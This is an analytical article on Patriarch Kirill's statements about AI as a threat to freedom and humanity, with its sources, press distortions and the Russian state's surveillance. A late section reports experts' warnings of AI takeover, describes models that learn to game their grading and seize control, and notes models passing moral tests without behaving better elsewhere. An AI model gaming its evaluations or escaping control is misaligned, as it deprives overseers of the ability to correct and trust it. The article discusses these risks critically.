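# Patriarch Kirill's statements on artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity and freedom

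## Patriarch Kirill and the record of his statements on AI

Patriarch Kirill of Moscow and all Rus' heads the Russian Orthodox Church (Moscow Patriarchate), the largest Eastern Orthodox church. Born Vladimir Gundyaev on 20 November 1946, he has held the office since 1 February 2009. Since 2019 he has publicly warned that digital technology can take away human freedom, and since 2024 he has connected artificial intelligence (AI) with the Apocalypse. His most widely reported statement on AI is an address he gave on 26 November 2026 to the World Russian People's Council, a public forum that he chairs.

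### The office and its limits

A patriarch is the first among the bishops of his church, not its sole ruler. Kirill governs the diocese of Moscow as its bishop. He also chairs the Holy Synod, a small group of senior bishops, and the Supreme Church Council, an executive body that includes the heads of the Church's departments. These two bodies direct the Church between its large councils. The assembled bishops hold authority over doctrine, so a speech by Kirill on AI carries weight with the clergy but does not create Church teaching. In his yearly report to the Moscow clergy, *Доклад Святейшего Патриарха Кирилла на Епархиальном собрании г. Москвы* (2025), he described AI as still on the agenda of the Synodal Commission on Bioethics and of a commission of the Inter-Council Presence, which prepares documents for church councils.

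Kirill also cannot make law, since Russia's constitution separates religious associations from the state. Speaking about the country's demographic crisis in *Выступление Святейшего Патриарха Кирилла на заседании Высшего Церковного Совета* (2025), he conceded that the Church has no political or legislative means of changing the situation.

He can make requests of the state, though, and officials often listen. The official edition of his works for 2019–2024, *Миссия Церкви в современном мире* (2025), includes a 2020 letter to the speaker of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, about a bill on removing children from their families, and a 2021 letter to the prime minister about surrogacy for foreigners. In an address at the Duma on 30 January 2025, *Доклад Святейшего Патриарха Кирилла на XIII Рождественских Парламентских встречах* (2025), Kirill thanked the deputies for granting the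 Church's request for a lower rate of social insurance contributions for traditional religious organisations.

The Russian state, which Kirill asks to control AI, is his ally. In a December 2024 speech that closes the same edition, he said that cooperation between Church and state on the present scale has no precedent in Russian history. He told the Moscow clergy that he met President Vladimir Putin many times in 2025. Church Times' *Patriarch Kirill defends 'Russian world'* (2024) quoted him praising Putin for resisting Western attempts to "impose values" on Russia. Analysts at OSW, a Polish research institute, write that the Church's leaders have approved of the invasion of Ukraine from the start and give the authorities a sacred and messianic justification for it.

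### Where he speaks

The World Russian People's Council first met in May 1993 at the Danilov monastery in Moscow, on the initiative of several civic organisations and with the blessing of the then patriarch. It has no public powers, although its name suggests a parliament. Orthodoxia News Agency's *Состоялось заседание идеологической сессии XXV Всемирного русского народного собора* (2023) lists the attendees at one session of the 25th council in November 2023: bishops and priests, state officials, the leaders of the Duma's party factions, senior clergy of other faiths, scholars, and delegates of Russian communities abroad. Zaimis reported that Putin joined that council's plenary by video. The 2026 plenary met in the Cathedral of Christ the Saviour in Moscow. *Религиозное мировоззрение — это гарантия суверенитета всего человечества* (Ivanov, 2026) gives its theme as the unity of the people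 and "spiritual sovereignty", meaning a nation's independence in faith and values.

The Christmas Readings are a church congress on education held in Moscow every January. More than 5,000 people attended the 2026 plenary in the State Kremlin Palace, according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *Итоговый документ XXХIV Международных Рождественских чтений «Просвещение и нравственность»* (2026). Kirill spoke in January 2025 at the Christmas Parliamentary Meetings, the part of the Readings held in the Duma. At the yearly Moscow diocesan assembly, he addresses his own priests and abbots about their work. He has also spoken about technology at Sarov, a closed town with a nuclear weapons research centre.

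### The Apocalypse and the Antichrist

The Apocalypse is the end of the present world as foretold in the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, which is also called the Apocalypse. In ordinary speech the word just means a catastrophe, but in Christian teaching the catastrophes are followed by the return of Christ, the last judgement and a renewed creation, so the outcome is good for the faithful. Kirill followed this teaching at the 2024 council, where, according to SPZh's *Patriarch Kirill* (2024), he said that Christians do not fear the end of the world but await Christ, who will destroy evil and judge the nations.

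The Antichrist is the deceiver who is to rule over humanity before Christ's return. The name occurs only in the letters of John, but tradition identifies him with the beast in Revelation, whose mark people must bear in order to buy or sell. In the Duma address, Kirill defined him as a person who will oppose Christ and everything that God has brought into human life, and who will hold power over the whole world. Kirill said the Antichrist will not descend from the sky or climb out of the underworld, and can gain strength only in a society that supports him. He left open what part AI might play in bringing this about.

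### The statements in order of date

| Date | Occasion | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2019 | Christmas interview on the state channel Rossiya 1 | Data about people could allow control over them from a single centre |
| 31 July 2019 | Visit to the nuclear centre at Sarov | Digital technology can endanger human freedom |
| 11 September 2024 | Cultural forum in St Petersburg | AI could threaten human existence; he mentions the Apocalypse |
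| 30 January 2025 | Christmas Parliamentary Meetings, State Duma | AI is more dangerous than nuclear energy and needs strict control |
| 25 June 2025 | Supreme Church Council | The changes that AI brings must not undermine basic human values |
| 16 December 2025 | Moscow diocesan assembly | Some priests prepare sermons with AI, which causes him "a certain alarm" |
| 27 January 2026 | Christmas Readings, Kremlin | Unchecked use of AI in schools could weaken pupils' own intelligence |
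| 20 November 2026 (date of the report) | Remark in the press | AI can find the weak points of a mass audience and work on them |
| 26 November 2026 | World Russian People's Council | People can keep AI under control only through will and morality, which need faith |

Patriarch Kirill speaks too often for any list of his statements on AI to be complete. By 1 December 2025, he had led 139 services that year, in addition to his meetings and speeches.

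The gap between 2019 and 2024 is still notable because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made AI a common subject. The closest he came to a statement on AI in those years is a passage in his October 2022 council address, in the collected works. His list of new dangers included refined methods of manipulating individual and mass consciousness and systems capable of total control over people, but did not name AI.

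The record contains few statements on AI from Kirill himself in 2023. The Church took part in the discussion through Vladimir Legoida, who heads its department for relations with society and the media. In November 2023 he joined a round table on the global challenges of AI, alongside the director of Sberbank's AI regulation centre (Orthodoxia News Agency, *В.Р. Легойда принял участие в круглом столе, посвященном глобальным вызовам*, 2023). Ordinary believers were also discussing AI, and Dushakova and Dushakova (2024) studied what was said about generative AI on the channels and social media of Orthodox communities from January to December 2023.

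By 2025 AI had become a routine subject of church business. Orthodoxia News Agency's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл возглавил очередное заседание Высшего Церковного Совета* (2025) says that the Supreme Church Council heard a report on AI that June from Bishop Siluan of Peterhof, the chairman of the bioethics commission. The same agency's *Ο Πατριάρχης Μόσχας για τις επιπτώσεις της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στην πνευματική ζωή* (2025) is the source for Kirill's remark about human values at that meeting. In December the Moscow diocese chose "the challenges of artificial intelligence and the pastoral response to them" as a theme for its 2026 clergy conferences. Kirill explained to his priests that parishioners were already asking artificial interlocutors about morality and belief, and that the clergy should not leave them without an answer.

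### How his words reach a reader

The best evidence is an official transcript. Kirill's press service publishes these on the Church's website, and long transcripts exist for the addresses of 30 January and 16 December 2025. Even transcripts need some care, because many pieces in the collected works, including the television interview of January 2019, are extracts, marked by titles beginning with "From". Kirill also departs from his script, so a prepared text can differ from the speech he gave. At the 2019 council he broke off partway, told the audience that he had more written down, and suggested that the rest might appear in print later.

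Most people who have heard of Kirill's views on AI know them from news reports, which usually join a few quoted sentences with a journalist's paraphrase. Several outlets covered his address of 26 November 2026 within hours, so their reports can be compared. *Патриарх Кирилл* (Ananyeva, 2026), the state broadcaster's report, directly quotes the central sentence, in which Kirill said that the fulfilment of "the prophecy of the Apocalypse" seems closer than ever. *Патриарх Кирилл призвал христиан укротить искусственный интеллект*, from the radio station Govorit Moskva, opened instead with the claim that the apocalypse will begin unless Christians tame AI. No quotation supports that wording, which turns Kirill's remark about how near the fulfilment seems into a conditional forecast.

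Kommersant and Govorit Moskva also differ in smaller ways. Kommersant's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ* (2026), which relies on the news agency TASS, reports that Kirill called AI a force more powerful than nuclear energy, while Govorit Moskva has nuclear weapons. They also cut the same passage differently. Kommersant prints his statement that people must preserve their will and morality, then an ellipsis, then "only faith in God gives this chance", so a reader could think he meant the chance to keep AI under control. Govorit Moskva omits the first statement without marking the cut, but includes the question missing from Kommersant, which is whether people have a chance of preserving these qualities in modern conditions. So in Kirill's argument, faith protects will and morality, which in turn make control of AI possible.

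Summaries are further removed from Kirill's own words. *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill says God will task Christians with taming AI* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, summarizes the speech in three short paragraphs written as if in Kirill's voice. Meduza warns that it may have rephrased or reordered the statements. Its summary does not contain the word "Apocalypse", which other outlets put in their headlines. An AI model translated the text into English, and an editor reviewed the translation. The summary is useful for the general content of the speech, but it can't support an argument about Kirill's exact words.

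The Russian phrase in Ananyeva's report is hard to translate because it can mean either a prophecy that the world will end or the prophecy in the Book of Revelation. A capital letter usually distinguishes the two in print, but a listener cannot hear it. Among English reports of the 2024 address, RT's *Russian Church warns of 'Apocalypse'* (2024) attributed Kirill's warning to his Church. A blog post, *Патриарх Кирилл* (2024), reports a more cautious statement, in which he mentioned "dystopian horror stories" of AI taking power but stressed that much about AI is "not yet fully understood and realized". A blog is weak evidence for a quotation, so this one should be checked against a transcript before anyone relies on it.

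The public evidence for two of the recent statements is even thinner. Vedomosti's *Патриарх назвал одну из главных опасностей ИИ* (2026) paraphrases the remark about a mass audience's weak points. The January 2026 warning about schools comes from a Greek report, Orthodoxia News Agency's *Μόσχας Κύριλλος* (2026), which also paraphrases him.

### How well Kirill knows the subject

Three days after the 2026 address, Russian media carried an account of Kirill's knowledge of AI from a TASS interview with Legoida, who in practice acts as the patriarch's spokesman. According to Kommersant's *В РПЦ рассказали об интересе патриарха Кирилла к ИИ* (2026), Legoida said that Kirill had spent a good deal of a recent meeting discussing AI with Herman Gref, the head of Sber (formerly Sberbank), Russia's largest bank and a developer of its own AI models. Legoida said that Gref and Alexander Vedyakhin, who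 accompanied Gref, admitted afterwards that the patriarch's grasp of the finer points had surprised them.

This account comes from the official responsible for the public image of Kirill's own Church, and it reports the two bankers' reaction second-hand. Lenta.ru's *В РПЦ рассказали о знаниях патриарха Кирилла в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) repeats the story from the same TASS interview, so it adds no independent confirmation. The bankers' surprise at Kirill's knowledge also depends on what they expected, and they may have expected little from a churchman of about eighty.

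Judging by the transcripts, Kirill described AI about as accurately as a well-informed newspaper reader would. In the Duma address he explained that AI programs learn from what people have made and then begin to draw on their own output, so that the human heritage may become inaccessible. Researchers have studied a related problem, the decline in quality of models that train on machine-made text. Kirill described "general artificial intelligence" as models able to think and learn like a human being, and he knew that forensic experts cannot always recognise a deepfake. In his December 2025 address he spoke correctly of large language models built on neural networks and of their use in scientific and legal writing. On the more technical points he relied on unnamed "specialists" and "some experts", and he did not name a model or a study in either address. He also gave no example to support his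 claim that practically all large Western AI programs promote political correctness.

But these were formal addresses, and a reader cannot tell what Kirill knows from what his staff looked up for him. A first-hand account from Gref or Vedyakhin of an unscripted conversation between Kirill and Gref would be better evidence.

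## AI as a means of controlling people from one centre

Patriarch Kirill's oldest argument about digital technology concerns the people who hold data about everyone else, and it does not depend on machines being intelligent. He made it on national television in his Christmas interview of 7 January 2019 and has since extended it to AI.

### The steps of the argument

Christian Today's *Your smartphone heralds the rise of the Antichrist, warns Russian Patriarch* quotes Kirill as saying that whenever people use their devices, somebody can find out where they are, what interests them and what scares them, "whether you turn on your location or not". He said that methods of using this information could appear "if not today, then tomorrow", and that whoever had the knowledge would have great power. If one centre held it all, he argued, one person could rule everyone. He pictures the Antichrist as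 such a ruler, "at the head of the worldwide web, controlling all of humankind". He concluded that no such centre should exist.

The first step is sound. A phone operator has to know which mast a handset is using, so turning off the location setting does not hide the handset from the operator. A person's searches also reveal their interests and often their worries. The later steps are weaker. Knowing what people fear helps others influence them but does not guarantee obedience. The data are also spread among rival companies and governments, which have good reasons not to pool them. The final step, from a single centre to a single ruler, comes from scripture, as Kirill acknowledged. In the Associated Press report, he introduces the Antichrist with the words "if we talk about the Christian view".

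Some of the coverage oversimplified Kirill's claim. In its headline, Christian Today presented the smartphone itself as a harbinger of the Antichrist, and The Moscow Times' *Russian Patriarch Warns ‘Antichrist’ Will Control Humans Through Gadgets* (2019) opens by reporting that dependence on technology will bring him. In the sentence both outlets quote, however, Kirill identifies the harbinger as control from a single point.

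Kirill gave a fuller version on 30 January 2019 at the Christmas Parliamentary Meetings in the State Duma. Orthodoxia News Agency published his remarks in Serbian translation. He argued that people would go along with such a system because the devil always tempts them through their desire for pleasure and comfort. Digital devices are comfortable, he said, so people will keep using them, and the devices will keep sending information to addresses their owners know nothing about. He mentioned talk that a worldwide store of this information already exists, but that its holders cannot yet work out how to use so much of it, and said that if they find a method tomorrow, they will rule the world.

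He also told the deputies that the Patriarchate constantly received appeals from people worried about electronic documents replacing paper ones, and that a council of bishops had adopted a document on personal data in 2013. *In the Beginning Was the Word… and in the End the Number?* (Knorre and Murashova, 2021) traces protests over such issues by Orthodox conservatives and fundamentalists back to the late 1990s, when the targets included barcodes and taxpayer identification numbers. Kirill himself had attacked the digital economy and credit cards in a television interview in January 2018, according to AsiaNews' *Putin’s future according to Patriarch Kirill*. His 2019 argument therefore took up a fear that many of his believers already had.

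He has also tried to calm that fear. During the pandemic, some believers identified the QR codes that proved vaccination with the mark of the Antichrist. Interfax's *Patriarch Kirill urges believers not to identify vaccination QR codes* (2021) reports that in December 2021 he called such talk sinful. He explained that people become slaves of the Antichrist by abandoning God in word and deed. On his account, the mark is only an outward sign of this, so no device or database can damn anyone by itself.

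### Losing freedom without noticing

On 31 July 2019 Kirill told nuclear scientists at Sarov that the only danger of new technologies is that they bring an "undoubted restriction or complete loss of human freedom". This translation follows Orthodoxia News Agency's Russian text. Interfax's English version, *Patriarch Kirill sees the threat of restricting human freedom in digital technologies* (2019), has "certain restrictions or even lack of freedom", which a reader could easily take to mean a few limited restrictions.

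Kirill added that digital civilisation can restrict freedom as far as possible without causing any discomfort, so a person may not even notice. This goes further than the Christmas interview, because he now described the loss of freedom as a result of relying on the technology, whether or not anyone had yet gathered the data in one place. The claim is also harder to test, because a user's feeling of being free is not evidence against it.

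In his Christmas interview of January 2021, Kirill distinguished two forms of control that his earlier statements had treated as one. Union of Orthodox Journalists' *Patriarch Kirill opposes total digital control over person* (2021) quotes him as saying that digital technology makes possible "not just observing a person, but managing human behaviour". He imagined a man of extraordinary intellect who leads humanity out of its crises and proposes that everyone carry a card, a key to whatever they need, in order to end crime. People with the card get food and education, and people without it lose everything. The ruler does not have to persuade anyone, because he controls people by controlling what they can get, as the beast in Revelation does by deciding who may buy and sell.

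### What he does not claim

Kirill does not ask anyone to give up technology. "We are not against progress!" he told the Duma in 2019, complaining that people dismiss such warnings as the talk of madmen or relics of the old order. He said society should use scientific achievements for its own good and remember those who refuse to use them. In the Christmas interview he objected to dependence on gadgets, which he called "falling into slavery".

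In the interview, he attributed the danger to how power is arranged, saying that "the structure itself presents a danger". If that is right, the good intentions of whoever runs the centre are no protection, since the next person to run it may not share them. The argument would also apply equally to governments and technology companies, whether in Moscow or Washington.

### AI and the weak points of a mass audience

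On 20 November 2026, Vedomosti reported Kirill's view that one danger of AI is that it can identify and analyse the weak points of a mass audience to influence people effectively.

The remark fills a gap in Kirill's 2019 argument, in which he said that those collecting data lacked a method for using it. AI can sort and summarise more text than any staff of analysts could read, and a chatbot can answer each person separately. In his January 2025 address to the Duma, Kirill had already warned that convincing forgeries could give malicious people powerful tools for manipulating public consciousness, and had described the large Western AI programs as instruments of political manipulation. In these passages, the danger is that people will use AI to manipulate others. Six days after the Vedomosti report, he raised a different danger, that AI itself might come to regard people as superfluous.

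An AI system may find a group's weak points, such as what its members fear, and still fail to change how they vote or spend, because they distrust the system, hear the opposite argument elsewhere or care more about something else. Only experiments that compare people's opinions and choices with and without such a system can show how large its effect is.

The card in his 2021 example would work without persuading anyone, so evidence about this kind of control has to come from the databases and identification systems that governments, including Russia's, are building.

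### The objection about the Russian state

As soon as the 2019 interview was broadcast, Russian internet users objected that Kirill was warning the world about control from one centre while his Church supported a government that monitors and censors its own citizens. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, cited the BBC's finding that some users accused the Church of "serving the regime". According to Coda Story, many took his words as an attempt to give divine authority to the Kremlin's limits on online expression. One user joked that Russia was banning the international internet to stop the Antichrist from coming out of it. The Week's *Smartphones knowing your 'location, interests and fears' is like the Antichrist* noted that Russia was reportedly working on an "independent Russian internet" at the time.

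Russia's record of surveillance gives the objection weight. Human Rights Watch (2022) reported that since at least 2017 the authorities had used cameras with facial recognition to identify and prosecute peaceful protesters. In July 2022 legislators passed a law obliging banks and state agencies to enter their clients' biometrics, such as facial images and voice samples, into one central database for the whole country. Banks did not need clients' consent, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Russian Government's Advance on Biometric Data* (2022).

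Kirill's 2019 speech to the Duma also supports his critics' case. He twice assured the deputies that the place where the world's information came together would be outside Russia. He called the concentration of data a problem that was perhaps not yet pressing in Russia, so a listener could conclude that the country had only foreigners to fear.

After the 2019 criticism, however, Kirill opposed specific Russian measures. In a December 2021 address, he defended QR codes against the charge of being the Antichrist's mark but criticised the government's plan to require them. He said the codes created a simple way to take away basic rights, such as freedom of movement, without a court, and that the real problem was how the system "could be used in the future".

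A year later he wrote to the speaker of the Duma about a bill on a unified state system for biometric data. Meduza's *Russian Patriarch Kirill urges State Duma to uphold ‘fundamental right’* (2022) quotes the letter, in which Kirill wrote that citizens have a "fundamental and unconditional right" to refuse biometric identification and that the law must guarantee that nobody suffers discrimination for refusing. He agreed with experts who say that any database of personal information can leak, and he complained that the public had had no chance to discuss the bill. A later proposal to tie sales of alcohol and tobacco to biometric identification resembled his imaginary card, though it covered much less essential purchases. Appia Institute's *Kirill’s requests to politicians* (2026) reports that he asked parliamentarians to block it in January 2026.

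Kirill objects to domestic as well as foreign surveillance, so a stronger criticism is that he defends only some people's freedom. His requests protect people who do not want to enrol in a digital system, many of them his own believers, but not protesters whom cameras identify in a crowd. He also sides with the government on censorship. In January 2025 he thanked the Duma for regulating online content that has a bad influence on Russians, especially the young, and urged it to consider a system for controlling the truthfulness of what appears in the media. An official with that power would decide what a whole country may read, and Kirill's own argument about structure is a reason to fear that power whoever holds it.

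Kirill's defenders could reply that private requests achieve more in Russia than public denunciation. In April 2021 Legoida, the Church's spokesman, said the authorities heard believers' concerns about new identification technology and were ready for dialogue, Orthodoxia News Agency reported. The defenders may be right, and the Duma would probably stop listening to a patriarch who attacked the security services. But such restraint limits the safeguard his Church has proposed. The Holy Synod epistle that Kirill cited in his 2022 letter called for public institutions, including the Church, to oversee digital identifiers, automated decisions and the collection of personal data. An overseer has to be willing to oppose the body it oversees. Kirill has opposed the authorities over QR codes and biometrics, but in these same appeals he has not mentioned the use of facial recognition against the government's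 opponents.

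## AI that decides for people, and the link to the Apocalypse

At a cultural forum in St Petersburg on 11 September 2024, Patriarch Kirill said that humanity will enter the age of the Apocalypse if it loses its religious faith while AI grows. He did not say what would happen if AI grew and people kept their faith, but his condition implies that the outcome would be better. His warning was therefore at least as much about unbelief as about AI. It did not involve the ruler who controls people through their data, who was central to his 2019 argument.

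Kirill gave a more everyday example at the Christmas Readings in January 2026, saying that the unchecked spread of AI in schools could weaken pupils' natural intelligence, according to Orthodoxia News Agency. A pupil who lets a program write an essay misses the practice in thinking. The word "unchecked" allows for supervised use. Pope Leo XIV has a similar worry, and wrote that letting technology override human creativity and intellect would mean "burying the talents" people have been given, according to Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026). Researchers could test Kirill's claim by comparing pupils who study with AI and pupils who study without it on work where neither group may use it.

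### The argument of November 2026

In his address of 26 November 2026, Kirill discussed national independence before turning to AI. In Ivanov's transcript, he imagines critics asking why Russia does not simply join the world's mainstream, which seems to bring rapid development. He answers that development means realizing one's own potential rather than copying others, and asks whether losing one's independence has ever guaranteed progress. According to the Israeli news site NEWSru's *Патриарх Кирилл* (2026), he then raised a similar question about AI, doubting that humanity could benefit from development if people lost the ability to make their own decisions. On this view, handing decisions to AI would be a loss even if AI decided well.

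Kirill granted that AI can help people as well as harm them. According to Meduza's summary, he objected that it claims the right to decide for people and so frees them from responsibility and the need to think. He said some people already take its advice as objective truth. AI can do this harm without being hostile. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage and follows its advice has given up the decision, even if the advice is good.

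He then turned to a worse danger, that AI could get out of control. He said that scientists who develop neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, are "sounding the alarm" about this, and Ananyeva reports that he thinks their fear has serious grounds. Others fear that AI will use an army of robots to run everything people need to live, and may then decide that people are a "superfluous link" in the production chain. Kirill asked what would happen to humanity in that case. At this point he said that the prophecies of the Apocalypse seemed closer than ever to being fulfilled.

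Kirill told Christians not to despair, because God will give them the mission of taming AI. He said AI is already stronger than people in many respects, but people still have two advantages, will and morality, and can surpass AI and keep it under control only through these. In his view, a world of unrestrained consumption and pleasure destroys both, and only faith in God offers a chance of preserving them.

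The reports do not explain how will and morality would control a machine. Kirill most plausibly means that people need will to refuse a convenient service and morality to know when to refuse it. People used to having every wish satisfied would not switch off the system that satisfies their wishes, even if they could. On this reading, his argument needs the attack on consumer life. That attack also continues his 2019 complaint that people accept digital control because their devices are comfortable.

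### How the press reported the address

A direct quotation from TASS in RT's *Патриарх Кирилл назвал ИИ более могущественной силой, чем ядерная энергия* (2026) shows that Kirill compared AI with nuclear energy. He said that many discoveries can serve good or harm, that the discovery of nuclear energy had already raised this dilemma, and that people now face a "far more powerful" force. Kommersant also reports a comparison with nuclear energy, but Govorit Moskva and another early report, Infox's *Христиане должны укротить ИИ, иначе будет апокалипсис* (2026), refer to nuclear weapons instead.

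Kirill's comparison of AI with nuclear physics, unlike a comparison with weapons, leaves room for good uses, because nuclear physics gave people power stations as well as bombs.

Infox also leaves out the words "others fear", so its readers would think Kirill himself was predicting the robot army. NEWSru, Kommersant and Ananyeva all make clear that he was describing other people's fear. He took it seriously enough to base his remark about the Apocalypse on it, but he did not say it would come true.

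Several headlines dropped the verb "seems", though Ananyeva's kept it. Vedomosti's headline, *Патриарх Кирилл увидел в развитии ИИ приближение апокалипсиса* (2026), said Kirill "saw" the apocalypse approaching, although the newspaper's summary has "seems". HuffPost Greece's *«Οι προφητείες του Ιωάννη είναι πιο κοντά από ποτέ»* (2026) put in quotation marks the claim that John's prophecies "are closer than ever". NEWSru also presented its headline as a quotation, saying that the fulfilment of the prophecies "is near" and "the cause is AI", but neither statement appears among the sentences it quotes from the speech. Infox's headline and the opening of Govorit Moskva's report both said an apocalypse would come unless Christians tame AI.

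### His earlier uses of apocalyptic language

Kirill has used apocalyptic language about very different subjects. In July 2013, when several Western countries were legalising same-sex marriage, he called such laws a dangerous "apocalyptic symptom" and said that a nation which passes them is on the path to self-destruction. On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he preached that the struggle had a metaphysical meaning. He presented gay pride parades as a test of loyalty to the powers that rule the West. He said the question was which side of God humanity would be on when God comes as judge, an image from the Gospel account of the last judgement.

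Kirill treats subjects as different as a marriage law, a war and a computer program as signs that people are turning away from God. By bringing in the end of the world, he tells his listeners that a choice about law, war or technology is also a choice for or against God. This makes the choice harder to discuss in terms of benefits and drawbacks.

In November 2024 Kirill sought to calm people by telling the World Russian People's Council that Christians do not fear the end of the world. He was speaking nine days after Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Patriarch Kirill dismisses nuclear fears* (2024) quotes him as saying that Russia's enemies were using "alarmism and speculation on the nuclear topic" to frighten people.

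A sceptic could conclude that Kirill adjusts his warnings to suit the Russian state. There is also a theological explanation. Christians who await the end without fear still have to resist the evil that comes before it, and in 2026 Kirill again told them not to despair. This makes the two speeches compatible in doctrine, but it doesn't explain why he calls for vigilance about AI while dismissing talk of nuclear war as a trick of the enemy.

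Prophecy in the Bible is often a warning rather than a forecast. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces the destruction of Nineveh, the people repent, and God spares the city. The condition Kirill set in 2024 works the same way, because people can prevent what he describes by keeping their faith. But his statements are of little use as forecasts. Nobody can show that the end did not "seem" close to him, and someone who heard about the apocalyptic symptom of 2013 learns nothing more about AI from hearing that the prophecies are nearer still. His habit of using this language isn't evidence that AI is safe either, so his claims about AI have to be tested separately.

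### Could people lose control of AI?

Kirill was right that experts are warning about AI. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the neural network method, said at the same event that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it. In Russia, RT cites Sergei Kuznetsov, a computer scientist at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, who thinks that the threats are real and that effective international control will be extremely difficult to set up.

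However, Christiano and Kirill describe different routes to disaster. In the scenario that Kirill repeated, AI takes over essential services and then decides that people are unnecessary. Christiano worries about training, in which developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models learn to game the grading. A system with this fault might seize control without considering whether humanity is needed.

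The difference affects the remedy. An engineer who rewards the wrong behaviour will get the same faulty model whether they are devout or an atheist. Will and morality could make a real contribution by helping a company or a government to hold back a dangerous model, perhaps at great sacrifice, but the fault in the training would still need a technical repair.

Kirill also warned that people will hand their decisions to AI, an idea that had become the subject of a public dispute the day before he spoke. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not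 to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). Axios stood by its report.

The quarrel shows that people in the industry are debating Kirill's concern. Kirill claims that AI asserts a right to decide, but the quarrel suggests a correction, because the people in Axios's report were ready to offer AI that right.

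Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Kirill, as reported, does not make this distinction, though he seems to need it. People have always let others, such as doctors and pilots, decide some things for them without becoming less human. Kirill's own tradition even recommends it, since an Orthodox novice gives up his will in obedience to an elder. Kirill could reply that the novice chooses this freely and that the elder will answer to God for his advice, while a program answers to nobody. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the objection to one about decisions for which nobody is responsible. A law that held a company or an official accountable for those decisions would remove part of the problem.

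### Metropolitan Tikhon on who directs AI

Metropolitan Tikhon (Shevkunov) of Simferopol and Crimea, another senior bishop of the Russian Orthodox Church, sees the danger in the people who control AI. RT's *Митрополит Тихон* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he warned of serious risks if people with selfish aims come to manage AI. The headline describes this as AI getting "out of control", although in the case Tikhon describes, people do control it.

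His view is easier to support than the robot army scenario, since fraudsters and forgers already use AI. It also suggests a simpler remedy, keeping AI in honest hands. That remedy is limited because honest developers can also train a model they fail to control, which is Christiano's worry. It also does not answer Kirill's own 2019 objection to any single centre of control, whoever runs it.

Kirill still fears human masters as well as machines. In the November address, before turning to AI, he said that a growing arsenal for influencing minds and feelings is meant to turn humanity into an "obedient mass" in the hands of a chosen few, according to Ivanov's transcript. The two dangers can exist together, and a precaution against one may not protect against the other.

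### Is morality a human advantage?

When Kirill calls morality a human advantage, he may mean that AI cannot behave morally, but experiments count against this. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on their ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

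The same experiments partly support Kirill's doubts. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results on separate audits. A model can therefore learn to do well on a moral test without behaving better elsewhere. Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This admission deserves extra weight because Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models behave well.

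AI can behave morally, then, but nobody can yet rely on it to do so in every situation. People are unreliable too, and someone who is honest at home may cheat at work. The evidence suggests that AI and people differ in how reliably they behave morally, while Kirill sees a difference in kind.

Kirill may instead mean that AI has no conscience and cannot be guilty before God. No test of behaviour could settle that. The lack of a conscience would also matter less for control than he supposes, because a machine without one would still be safe if it always behaved well, and a person with one might fail to stop a machine that behaved badly.

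The concept of will raises a difficulty within the argument. In the feared scenario, an AI takes charge of the means of life and decides that people are unnecessary. Anything that did this would have a will in the ordinary sense, since it would be pursuing an end against resistance. Kirill could answer that for a Christian the will is the freedom to choose between good and evil, which no program has. But an AI without that freedom could still be very hard to stop.

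### From morality to faith

Many people share Kirill's fear without sharing his faith, and the last step of his argument gives them little reason to adopt it. Christiano's worry, for example, rests on how developers train models and has no religious premise. A single society of unbelievers that kept its self-discipline and set firm limits on AI would refute Kirill's claim that "only" faith gives people a chance. Faith also does not reliably keep believers from handing their work to a machine. Kirill himself told the Moscow clergy in 2025 that some priests prepare their sermons with AI.

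A more modest and more defensible claim is that religious people may find it easier to refuse a convenient machine because they are used to giving things up, for example by fasting. Researchers could test this by comparing how much believers and unbelievers of similar age and education depend on AI. The reports of the November address mention no such evidence.

A better argument for faith rests on human worth rather than self-discipline. If people matter because they are intelligent and useful, they have no good answer to a more intelligent and useful AI that concludes they are superfluous. Christianity teaches that people matter because God made them in his image, so a more intelligent machine does not reduce their worth. The image of a "production chain" fits this argument well, because only someone who values people for their output could call them a superfluous link in it.

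Unbelievers can justify the same protection without appealing to God. Immanuel Kant held that every person is an end and never merely a means, and human rights law protects people without requiring proof of their abilities. A believer and an unbeliever could therefore agree, for different reasons, that nobody should build a system that ranks people by their usefulness. To justify the word "only", Kirill would have to show that convictions like Kant's fade in a society that has stopped believing in God.

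## Regulation and the role Kirill gives to Russia

In November 2026 Patriarch Kirill told Christians that God would give them the task of taming AI. He had set out the measures he wants from the state earlier, in his address to the State Duma on 30 January 2025.

### What Kirill asked of the Duma

Kirill told the deputies that Russians need not reject AI, but that it must come under "very strict control by the state and society". In 2026, Kommersant recalled his position but mentioned only the appeal to the state. The omission changes the meaning, because if society shares control, journalists, scientists and churches can also examine how officials use AI. Kirill did not explain how society would do this.

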